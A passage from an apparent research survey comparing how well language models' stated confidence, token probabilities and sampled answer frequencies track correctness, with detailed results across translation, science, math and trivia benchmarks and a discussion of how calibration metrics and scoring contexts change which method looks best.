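|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy (normalized for ECE) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Stated: list of doubtful parts | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Stated: number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Stated: phrase for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Stated: number for each token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
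| Stated: phrase for each token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Stated methods found errors better than both token scores in five of the ten combinations of model and language, and the token scores never significantly beat every stated method. However, there were five stated methods and only two token scores, which gave the stated methods more chances to come out best. A user would have to pick a method in advance, and the best one differed between models. Rating each word with a phrase was the best method for Llama3-70B and the worst for Aya23. On AUROC, entropy was best for Aya23 and stated numbers were best for Llama3-70B.

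Normalized entropy had the lowest average ECE for both models, but this is weak evidence that it can find errors. Flagging tokens at random, at the same rate as errors occur, gives an expected F1 equal to the error rate. The random baseline's F1 was 0.04 for Aya23 and 0.06 for Llama3-70B, so only about one token in twenty was wrong. A constant confidence of about 95% would therefore have had an ECE near zero without distinguishing wrong tokens from correct ones.

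The stated and token scores were barely correlated, with average rank correlations of −0.07 to 0.17, lower than the 0.42 that Kumar and colleagues found for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence in these translations was therefore more than a noisy version of token probability, and using both scores might catch more errors than using either alone.

### Long scientific answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of confidence on the same stored responses, so differences between the scores cannot come from differences between the answers. It tested instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. Responses averaged 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set and 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On multiple-choice sets, the models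 reasoned separately about whether each option was correct.

The four scores were stated confidence, P(True), sampled frequency from ten responses, and claim-conditioned probability (CCP). To compute CCP, a second model sorts the likely alternatives to each token into those that keep the meaning and those that contradict it. Each token's confidence therefore ignores differences in wording alone, and CCP is the product of these confidences over the whole response.

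Only sampled frequency was well calibrated. The instruction-tuned models stated a few high values whether they were right or wrong, and many models gave P(True) values close to 1. CCP scores were near zero for almost every response. Much of that failure comes from multiplying confidences over many tokens. Even if every token in a 2,403-token response had a confidence of 0.999, the product would be only 0.09. The researchers did not include length-normalized likelihood, which corrects for this. The study therefore shows that stated confidence is unreliable on long scientific answers, but not that it is worse than the best available token score.

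Stated confidence did somewhat better in reasoning models, most clearly in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on the two hardest sets. In a separate experiment, the gpt-oss models put nearly all the option-letter probability on one letter. Tian and colleagues would have predicted this pattern of a damaged token score and a more useful stated one. But the two experiments used different prompts, and Müller and colleagues report this pattern for only one model family.

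### Why the final answer looks certain

A reasoning model writes a long working text before it answers. By the end, the text usually contains the answer already, so the model is mostly copying when it writes the answer out. The probability of the answer tokens then measures how well the answer follows from that text, including any mistakes in it. The model's overall probability for an answer $a$ is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ it might have written:

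$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model reasons its way to 42 in six attempts out of ten and to 48 in the other four, each time giving its answer tokens a probability close to 1. The sampled frequency of 42 is only 0.6, because the uncertainty is in the choice of reasoning, which the answer-token probability does not measure.

How extreme the token probabilities become depends on how the model reasons. In the option-letter experiment by Müller and colleagues, gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities became extreme. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their written reasoning. Their probabilities stayed more spread out, and their calibration was largely preserved or better than in the base models. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but they could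 not test it because the developers have not disclosed enough about how the models were trained.

One remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the answer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* compares this with scoring the answer alone, using three sets of mathematical word problems and five open models, including both reasoning and ordinary chat models. Scores from the full response had a lower ECE than scores from the answer tokens for every model and dataset, though some differences were within the margin of error. Most tokens are nearly certain in both correct and wrong responses, but wrong responses contain slightly more uncertain ones. If 20 tokens in a 500-token response have a probability of 0.3 and the rest are certain, the length-normalized likelihood is 0.95. With 40 such tokens, it is 0.91.

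Differences this small may mostly reflect how hard the question is. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, computed the length-normalized likelihood of 5,400 responses by Qwen3-8B to math problems. They chose one right and one wrong response to each of 2,700 problems, so a score that tracked only difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.5. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.52, which means it barely distinguished right from wrong responses to the same problem. About 91% of its values were between 0.7 and 0.9.

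### Reinforcement learning for correct answers

Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning that, unlike RLHF, rewards answers a program finds correct rather than answers people prefer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied how this training affects confidence, using the base model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and another on mathematical problems. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

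They prompted the trained models to state a confidence and also averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens. For comparison, they trained three separate classifiers to predict whether an answer was right: two full language models with different loss functions, and a linear probe of the trained model's internal state. The table shows results on the kinds of question used in training.

| Confidence score | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC |
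|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Trained for correctness, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Trained for correctness, answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Trained for correctness, classifier (log loss) | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Trained for correctness, classifier (Brier loss) | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Trained for correctness, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
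| Trained for correctness and calibration, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Same, after a short supervised stage, stated | – | – | 0.08 | 0.78 |

In models trained for correctness alone, stated confidence was never better than the score from the answer tokens, but their calibration was almost equal. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the token score had a slightly lower ECE, at 0.42 against 0.46 for the model trained on HotpotQA and 0.43 against 0.49 for the one trained on mathematics. Both measures were very overconfident.

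The model's stated confidence on HotpotQA was extreme. The model got 63% of the questions right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37, the same as its error rate. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get exactly these results.

The answer tokens' probabilities were nearly as overconfident, which Damani and colleagues attribute to the model committing to an answer while it reasons. But the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, so small differences close to 1 still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A researcher with labelled questions could therefore have rescaled them into a useful score. Müller and colleagues warn that rescaling cannot repair probabilities that have collapsed, because the information is gone, but these probabilities still contained it. The stated confidence had no such information to recover.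 On mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.52, neither score was much use.

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward so that the model also had to state its confidence accurately. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ the stated confidence, the reward was:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where the reward is $p^2$. So the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. It gains nothing from deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

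This change to the reward cut the ECE of stated confidence on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the earlier model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number lowered the ECE only to 0.34. Most of the calibration error in this experiment therefore came from what the reward had left out. Even after the change, the AUROC of stated confidence on HotpotQA (0.69) was slightly below that of the earlier model's answer tokens (0.72).

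### Released reasoning models

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*, cite Damani and colleagues as evidence that stated confidence usually does worse than token probabilities in models trained with reinforcement learning. Their own results are less simple, and come from nine open reasoning models in the Qwen3, Nemotron and DeepSeek families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All nine answered two sets of math problems, and six also answered free-text questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and WebQuestions.

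| Score | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual questions | ECE, all | Brier score, all | AUROC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of whole response | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Likelihood of answer tokens | 0.147 | 0.445 | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Sampled frequency, 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

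Stated confidence did worse than the likelihood of the whole response on every measure, but better than the likelihood of the answer tokens, the kind of score that Damani and colleagues had used. (Both likelihoods are length-normalized.) So whether "token probability" beats stated confidence in these models depends on which tokens the researcher counts. The differences in AUROC are small, and none of the three single-response scores is good for finding mistakes.

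Zollo and colleagues may disagree with Damani and colleagues about the answer tokens because they used different models. Damani and colleagues started from a base model and trained it only to answer correctly, while Zollo and colleagues used finished models whose developers had trained them more broadly. Zollo and colleagues also let each model reason again before it stated a confidence. They chose the prompt from ten candidates written by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, using results from some of the same models and datasets. The ten prompts performed similarly in that trial (ECE between 0.195 and 0.227), so a different wording would probably not have changed the ranking.

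Zollo and colleagues found that sampled frequency was much better calibrated than stated confidence, even on factual questions, where stated confidence had almost three times the average error. In the 2023 study, stated confidence usually had the lower calibration error on TriviaQA and SciQ. Zollo and colleagues instead tested models that reason before they answer and are much smaller than GPT-4, and they drew 100 samples rather than ten. Small models get more trivia questions wrong, so habitually stating high confidence increases their calibration error more. Calibration error did rise sharply as accuracy fell, for both stated confidence and the likelihood of the whole response.

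The likelihood's calibration was easy to improve without labelled answers. Zollo and colleagues had each model answer some questions twice, recorded whether the two answers agreed, and fitted a curve that predicted the chance of agreement from the likelihood of a response. This cut the average ECE of the whole-response likelihood from 0.197 to 0.069. The AUROC stayed at about 0.65 because the curve hardly changed the order of the responses. They did not adjust stated confidence in the same way, so the gap of 0.07 between the unadjusted likelihood and stated confidence is weak evidence that one is a better guide than the other.

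### Probabilities of the confidence digits

Some researchers use "token probability" for a different quantity. Wang and colleagues report results for a "token probability" estimator that ignores the tokens of the answer. It reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." when the model writes its confidence. If $P(d)$ is the probability of digit $d$, the score is:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

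Suppose a model is about to write a confidence of 0.9, and its probabilities for the digit after the decimal point are 0.6 for 9, 0.3 for 8 and 0.1 for 5. The score is the average of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 weighted by those probabilities, which is 0.83. It is a smoothed version of stated confidence that includes the alternatives the model didn't write.

As expected, the two scores were almost the same. For a Qwen3-8B model trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues, the written number had an ECE of 0.145 and an AUROC of 0.824 on mathematics, and the digit score had 0.150 and 0.836. Neither score is the probability of the answer, so this result doesn't show that the difference between stated confidence and token probability has disappeared. The paper's "self-consistency" score is also based on stated confidence. It averages the confidences stated in the responses that agree with the majority,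 whereas sampled frequency counts those responses.

Wang and colleagues' results help explain why stated confidence is weak in reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses they sampled from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B on mathematical problems had a stated confidence below 0.5. A model can learn from a calibration reward only through the confidence values it produces, so training rarely covers the low ones. They therefore first trained Qwen3-8B on examples with confidences spread across the whole range. Adding this stage before reinforcement learning lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863.

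### Access to token probabilities

All the reasoning models in these comparisons have public weights, so researchers can read the probability of every token. For a commercial model, they can read only the probabilities its developer's interface returns. Tao and colleagues obtained token probabilities for 13 GPT, Gemini and Grok models in their 2025 study. But if an interface returned probabilities only for a reasoning model's visible answer, researchers could calculate the answer-token score, which did worst in Zollo and colleagues' comparison, but not the likelihood of the whole response, which also depends on the reasoning tokens. Researchers can still compare stated confidence with sampled frequency on any model they can query.

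## Does the winner depend on the metric?

The winner depends on the metric in the 2023 study by Tian and colleagues. When the prompt simply asked for one guess and one probability, stated confidence beat sampled frequency on ordinary ECE in 12 of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. It won in only eight when the metric was accuracy after dropping the least confident answers.

### The 2023 results by metric

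The table counts how often stated confidence won in the results of Tian and colleagues, who tested five models on each dataset. AUC, the area under the selective accuracy curve, is the measure based on dropping the least confident answers.

| Measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 15 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 15 of 15 |
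| Brier score after temperature scaling | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
| AUC | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 15 |

All four measures favor stated confidence in only six pairs, and four of those are on TruthfulQA. Five of the 15 differences in AUC are smaller than 0.015, so the eight-to-seven split on that measure is effectively a draw.

The choice of metric affects the result most on TriviaQA, where stated confidence had looked best. The next table shows three reversals there and one in the other direction on SciQ. Each cell gives stated confidence first and sampled frequency second. Lower values are better except for AUC.

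| Model and dataset | ECE | Scaled ECE | Scaled Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.049 / 0.074 | 0.059 / 0.079 | 0.160 / 0.117 | 0.839 / 0.915 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.071 / 0.151 | 0.067 / 0.124 | 0.186 / 0.156 | 0.793 / 0.865 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.024 / 0.078 | 0.038 / 0.067 | 0.084 / 0.077 | 0.937 / 0.950 |
| Claude 2, SciQ | 0.204 / 0.181 | 0.054 / 0.176 | 0.201 / 0.237 | 0.776 / 0.762 |

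On TriviaQA, Llama-2's stated confidence had less than half the calibration error of its sampled frequency, but using stated confidence to decide which answers to skip would have left more wrong answers. Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern on SciQ. Its stated confidence was too high, but fitting one parameter corrected most of that, and stated confidence then did better than sampled frequency on every measure.

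Stated confidence won every comparison on scaled ECE, but this is less impressive than it looks because temperature scaling could do little to improve sampled frequency. An answer that appears in all ten samples has a confidence of exactly 1. Its log-odds are infinite, so dividing them by a temperature changes nothing. Temperature scaling can still lower a stated confidence of 0.95 to fit the data.

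The TruthfulQA results suggest that many sampled frequencies were exactly 1, which temperature scaling cannot change. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 yields a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the accuracy, and a large enough temperature moves any confidence between 0.5 and 1 close to 0.5. But after scaling, the sampled frequencies still had Brier scores of 0.335 to 0.405, worse than a constant 0.5 for all five models. Stated confidence scored better than 0.25 for three of the models, but not for GPT-3.5 (0.322) or Llama-2 (0.266). A token score read directly from the model's probabilities would rarely be exactly 1, so scaling might have helped it much more.

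### How ECE can favor an uninformative score

Suppose a model says 0.9 after every answer. If it gets 88% of an easy set of questions right, its ECE is 0.02. If it gets 45% of a hard set right, its ECE is 0.45. Its AUROC is 0.5 on both sets. The ECE is higher on the second set because the questions are harder, not because the model has become worse at judging its answers.

Suppose a second score on the easy set gives 80 of 100 answers a confidence of 0.99, and 78 of those are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.95, and only 10 of those are right.

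| Score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9, easy questions | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.9, hard questions | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 or 0.95, easy questions | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.86 |

The second score has five times the calibration error of the constant on the same questions, but it is far more useful to anyone who can act on it, because dropping the 20 answers at 0.95 raises accuracy from 88% to 97.5%. An engineer with labelled examples could remap 0.99 to 0.975 and 0.95 to 0.50, which would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.070. Remapping the constant could not reduce its Brier score below 0.106.

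Tian and colleagues write that ECE "completely fails to capture the confidences' discriminative power", so they also reported other measures. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, makes the same objection and reports ECE together with AUROC and the Brier score.

There is less agreement on which metric to prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable and less useful for deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match accuracy. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, but in the table it slightly favors the constant. So before recalibration, even the Brier score can obscure which of two confidence scores is more informative.

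Raw ECE is also a harsher test for some token scores than for stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* notes that ECE treats a score as the probability that an answer is correct, which a token score need not be. With stated confidence, the user asks the model for that probability directly, as a percentage.

### Did the stated numbers just happen to be near the accuracy?

A chat model that habitually states a confidence of 0.8 or 0.9 will look well calibrated wherever it gets 80% or 90% of the questions right. The models' stated confidences came closest to their accuracy on TriviaQA. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so the five models' average stated confidence there was within 2 to 7 points of their accuracy. Sampled frequency had an ECE of 0.074 to 0.151 on the same dataset. A constant confidence within seven points of accuracy would have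 had a lower ECE than sampled frequency for all five models, so this habit alone could in principle have produced every case on TriviaQA where stated confidence had the lower ECE.

It did not produce them entirely, because the stated numbers contained some information. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, its AUC equals its accuracy $a$, and its Brier score follows from the accuracy and the ECE:

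$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + \text{ECE}^2$$

Claude 2's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.903 on TriviaQA and a scaled ECE of 0.071. If the model had stated the same confidence for every answer, those figures would imply an accuracy of 90.3% and a Brier score of 0.093. The reported Brier score is 0.141, which suggests an accuracy of about 84%. The AUC was therefore higher than the accuracy, so Claude 2's less confident answers were wrong more often. The other four models' reported Brier scores are also higher than constant confidence would give. The gap is smallest for Llama-2, at 0.186 reported versus 0.169.

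On TriviaQA and SciQ together, stated confidence beat the sampled frequency in eight of ten comparisons on ECE but only four of ten on AUC. Its average AUC was lower on both datasets, at 0.870 against 0.896 on TriviaQA and 0.735 against 0.765 on SciQ. Its advantage on ECE here seems to come more from the level of the stated numbers than from the models' ability to pick out their mistakes.

Prompting for four guesses instead of one greatly reduced the average ECE of stated confidence, but average AUC fell slightly, from 0.712 to 0.691, and the scaled Brier score barely moved (0.201 to 0.198). If considering alternatives had helped the models recognize their errors, AUC should have risen. These results support the view that the extra guesses mostly lowered confidence in the top answer, which rescaling could do with less computation.

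TruthfulQA is the best evidence that the overall level of confidence does not explain everything. Stated confidence was not close to accuracy there (ECE 0.345 to 0.440), yet it had the higher AUC for four of the five models, often by a lot. For GPT-4, AUC was 0.622 with stated confidence and 0.462 with repeated sampling, and for Claude 2 it was 0.573 and 0.319. Giving every answer the same confidence could not produce this advantage, because it would not separate right answers from wrong ones. Asking for a probability seems to have captured uncertainty that repeated sampling missed, perhaps because the models repeated the same popular falsehood in every sample.

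When choosing from a list of likelihood phrases, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also used markedly less confident ones on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA or SciQ. Their stated confidence therefore partly reflected the greater difficulty of the questions, though it did not fall nearly enough. AUC computed within one dataset does not measure these differences between datasets, which might be useful to someone who asks about many subjects.

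AUC also has a weakness here, because it rises with accuracy and the two methods did not always produce the same answer. If one method got 60% of its answers right and the other 50%, the first would have an AUC 0.10 higher even if neither score could rank answers. Taking the most common of ten answers usually improves accuracy a little, so the effect of accuracy on AUC probably favored sampled frequency on most datasets. It could also have contributed to the TruthfulQA result. But to explain the whole gap for Claude 2, asking for a probability would have had to raise accuracy by 25 points, which is hard to believe. An AUROC for each score would have settled the question, but the paper doesn't report one.

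### When half the answers are tied at 95%

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that even two measures of ranking can disagree. They had Qwen3-32B, an open chat model, classify short texts from four datasets. Two cover the sentiment of movie reviews, one the topics of Yahoo! Answers questions, and one how well Amazon products match shoppers' searches. The token score was the probability of the category label, and the stated confidence was a percentage the model gave with the label.

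The model's percentages took very few values. On SST-2, a set of 872 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative, it used only eight, and more than half of its answers got exactly 95%. If a user wants the accepted labels to be at least 98% accurate, rejecting the least confident 23.6% is not quite enough, since it gives 97.9%. The next available threshold rejects 39.7%, because tied answers must be rejected together.

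The table gives averages over the four datasets. AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is essentially the same as the AUC in the 2023 study. The researchers computed it in two ways, which make different assumptions about the curve between adjacent thresholds.

| Score, Qwen3-32B | AUROC | AUARC, stepwise | AUARC, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, one guess | 0.661 | 0.713 | 0.758 |
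| Stated percentage, two guesses | 0.689 | 0.731 | 0.757 |
| Label probability | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Sampled frequency, four samples | 0.573 | 0.683 | 0.808 |

With one guess, stated confidence scores higher than the label probability on AUROC but lower on the stepwise AUARC. The two measures treat ties differently. AUROC gives half credit for a tied pair, while the stepwise curve gives none until the user has rejected the entire tied block. The label probability has practically no ties, so the stepwise curve's handling of them barely affects its score.

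Linear interpolation reverses the verdict again, even with the same answers and confidences. It draws a straight line between thresholds, as though accuracy improved steadily within a block of tied answers. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the user rejects everything. A constant score has no thresholds in between, so its line runs straight from the overall accuracy to 100%. The constant 0.9 from the easy questions above would therefore get an area of 0.94, although its true selective accuracy is 0.88 at every point. Sampled frequency with four samples is nearly as coarse. In the researchers' comparison of five methods, it ranks best under linear interpolation and worst under stepwise interpolation.

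Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation, and they are right for a user who has to set a threshold. It is a little strict, since the user could also reject tied answers at random and get a result between two steps. They found linear interpolation in the published code of several earlier studies. Tian and colleagues do not describe how their AUC handles ties, which matters because a sampled frequency out of ten is also a coarse score. This is another reason not to rely on the exact count of eight wins in 15.

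Ties do lower the stepwise AUARC of stated confidence. When the researchers replaced each written percentage with an average weighted by the probabilities of its digits, the stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, above the label probability's 0.723, while AUROC hardly changed (0.661 to 0.670). Asking for two guesses also put stated confidence ahead on both measures. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, stated confidence was ahead on both with only one guess (stepwise AUARC 0.739 against 0.711, AUROC 0.659 against 0.529). The label probability was then close to useless for ranking, as expected if the model had already settled on a label in its reasoning.

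The percentage and the label probability came from different prompts, so the labels may have differed in accuracy, which affects AUARC but not AUROC. Switching from linear to stepwise doesn't have this problem, and it changes the result for stated confidence by 4.5 points, far more than the one-point gap between the two scores.

The study's ECE figures also favor stated confidence (0.235, against 0.283 for token probability), but they are puzzling. Confidences drawn at random between 0 and 1 have a reported ECE of 0.223, which is better than either score. Under the usual formula with ten bins, random confidences should have an ECE of about 0.25 at best, and more when accuracy is far from 50%. The ranking results are therefore safer to rely on.

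### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known public record of stated confidence in recent models is Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard, expert-written questions in dozens of subjects. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and the leaderboard lists its accuracy and the calibration error of its stated confidence. This error is a root mean square, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, so large gaps count for more and the result is never lower than the ECE with the same bins.

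In late November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 39 points. The second had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20 points. The third, which Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an accuracy of 46.4% and an error of 51 points. The Wikipedia article also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 44.3% and 38 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with 36.2% and 47 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent addition, has an accuracy of 46.1%, but the leaderboard gives no calibration error for it.

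These errors are many times larger than the 0.024 that GPT-4's stated confidence achieved on TriviaQA, but much of the difference comes from the questions. The organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which lowered accuracy from the start. As with the constant 0.9, consistently high confidence that causes little error on easy questions causes a large error on hard ones. When the test came out, every model had an accuracy below 10% and an error above 80%, about what a model would get by always claiming 90%. Faulty answer keys may add to the error. An encyclopedia entry on *Humanity's Last Exam* cites a July 2025 investigation by the research group FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

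An overconfident model's calibration error falls as its accuracy rises, even if its confidence stays the same. In an August 2025 copy of the same leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the top model had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. The current leader's accuracy is 29 points higher, but its error is only 11 points lower. If the two models had the same average confidence, the error should have fallen by about 29 points, so the newer model is probably more confident as well as more accurate.

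The model with an error of 20 is an exception. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, so it must have stated 66.5% or less on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had nearly the same accuracy but more than twice the error. But a model that stated 66% confidence on every question would also get an error of about 20, and the board reports no AUROC that would rule this out. It also reports no token scores, so it can't show whether the models' token probabilities would have done better or worse on the same questions.

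## Does the winner depend on how the token probability is read?

A token score is the probability of an answer given the text before it, called the scoring context, so it can change even if the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, measured how much this affects the comparison with stated confidence. They changed only the scoring context and kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed. Switching between two reasonable contexts changed whether stated confidence or the token score had the lower ECE in 8 of 20 cases.

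### One answer in four contexts

Kim and Kang tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B) on questions from four datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects from MMLU. None of the questions included answer options. Each pair of model and dataset is one setting, which gives 20 settings with roughly 700 to 1,200 questions each.

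The models answered the one-guess prompt from the 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which asks for a short guess and its probability in the same reply. The stated percentage and the likelihood therefore apply to the same answer, which makes this close to the direct test missing from the earlier studies of free-text questions.

Suppose a model answers "Rembrandt" when asked who painted *The Night Watch*. To get a token score, the researchers give the model some context followed by "Rembrandt" and take the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in the name. The model generates nothing at this step, so the context can differ from the prompt that produced the answer. The table shows averages over the 20 settings for four contexts.

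| Text before "Rembrandt" | Mean token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The same, but with "Answer:" as the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| The question, an instruction to give only a short guess, and "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The full prompt that produced the answer, and "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in every row because the stated numbers never changed. It separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the token score did when the token score came from a bare question, and somewhat worse when the token score came from the original prompt. The token score's AUROC was higher with the original prompt than with the bare question in all 20 settings. This changed which score had the higher AUROC in 13 settings, and in eight of those the 95% intervals excluded a tie in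 both contexts.

On ECE, the same move shifted the gap between the two scores by 0.287 on average, and all eight reversals were clear of a tie. But the token score still had the lower average ECE in every context, at about 0.31 against 0.43 for stated confidence. The average result in 2023 was the opposite. In an earlier version of Kim and Kang's paper, with three of the five models, stated confidence was slightly ahead after a bare question (by 0.029) and the token score was ahead under the confidence prompt (by 0.060).

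### Why accuracy decides which context looks calibrated

Across all the settings, the models got about 42% of the questions right and stated an average confidence of about 0.86. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question, about 27 points too low, and 0.73 after the original prompt, about 31 points too high. Because these errors are similar in size, the average ECE hardly depends on the context, even though the scores are very different.

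In a single setting, the errors don't cancel out. The table shows how far each average score would be from the accuracy on easy, medium and hard question sets if the scores stayed the same.

| Accuracy | Stated confidence (0.86) | Token score, bare question (0.15) | Token score, original prompt (0.73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

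When accuracy is 30%, the token score is closer to it in both contexts. When accuracy is 85%, stated confidence is closer in both. At 60%, the winner depends on the context, as it does anywhere between about 50% and 79% with these averages. These limits are only approximate because real scores vary from answer to answer, but a low token score can look well calibrated simply because the questions are hard.

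The same arithmetic helps explain the difference from 2023, when models such as GPT-4 got most TriviaQA questions right, so their high stated confidence added little calibration error.

AUROC does not depend on the level of the scores, so higher scores alone cannot explain its rise from 0.568 to 0.757. Kim and Kang also tested whether recalibration would remove the difference between contexts, using isotonic regression to fit a rising curve from token scores to accuracy separately for each context. The Brier score was still 0.196 after a bare question and 0.170 after the original prompt, so the original prompt made the token scores more informative as well as higher. A curve fitted in one context also worked poorly in the other, raising the Brier score by 0.124 or 0.149, depending on the direction.

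### Which part of the prompt matters

Unlike a bare question, the original prompt tells the model to give only a short guess, shows a template for the reply, asks for a probability, and uses "Guess:" instead of "Answer:". Kim and Kang separated the effects of these changes by scoring the same answers under four prompts, each with both labels.

| Prompt | Mean score, "Answer:" | Mean score, "Guess:" | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" |
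|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without its request for a probability | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.612 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give only a short guess raised AUROC the most, by 0.109 with "Guess:" as the label, out of a total rise of 0.208 from the first cell to the last. Changing the label under the bare question added 0.062, and the reply template added 0.040. The request for a probability changed AUROC by only 0.002, but it raised the average score from 0.663 to 0.732. These contributions depend on the order of the changes. If the label stays "Answer:" until the last step, the instruction adds 0.173.

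A likely reason is that many chat models would answer a plain question with a full sentence, such as "*The Night Watch* was painted by Rembrandt". "Rembrandt" then has a low probability as the first word, even if the model almost always names him in its answer. An instruction to give only the guess removes most of the uncertainty about how to start, so the uncertainty that remains is more about which painter to name.

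Results from Xia and colleagues fit this explanation. They measured the likelihood of short answers under ten differently worded instructions that all told the model to be concise. The likelihoods of equivalent answers had an average standard deviation of only 0.06 on SciQ and 0.05 on PopQA. Rewording an instruction to be brief therefore matters much less than omitting the instruction.

In that study, the likelihood also had a lower ECE than stated confidence (0.08 versus 0.15 on SciQ, and 0.39 versus 0.61 on PopQA). Small wording changes would not reverse gaps this large, but scoring the answers after a bare question might.

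### Scoring an answer in the prompt that produced it

The original prompt has a built-in advantage because the models chose their answers by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. An answer therefore tends to be probable in the context that produced it. To measure this effect, Kim and Kang had each model answer the questions again with only the short-answer instruction. The two prompts led to different answers for about 60% of the questions.

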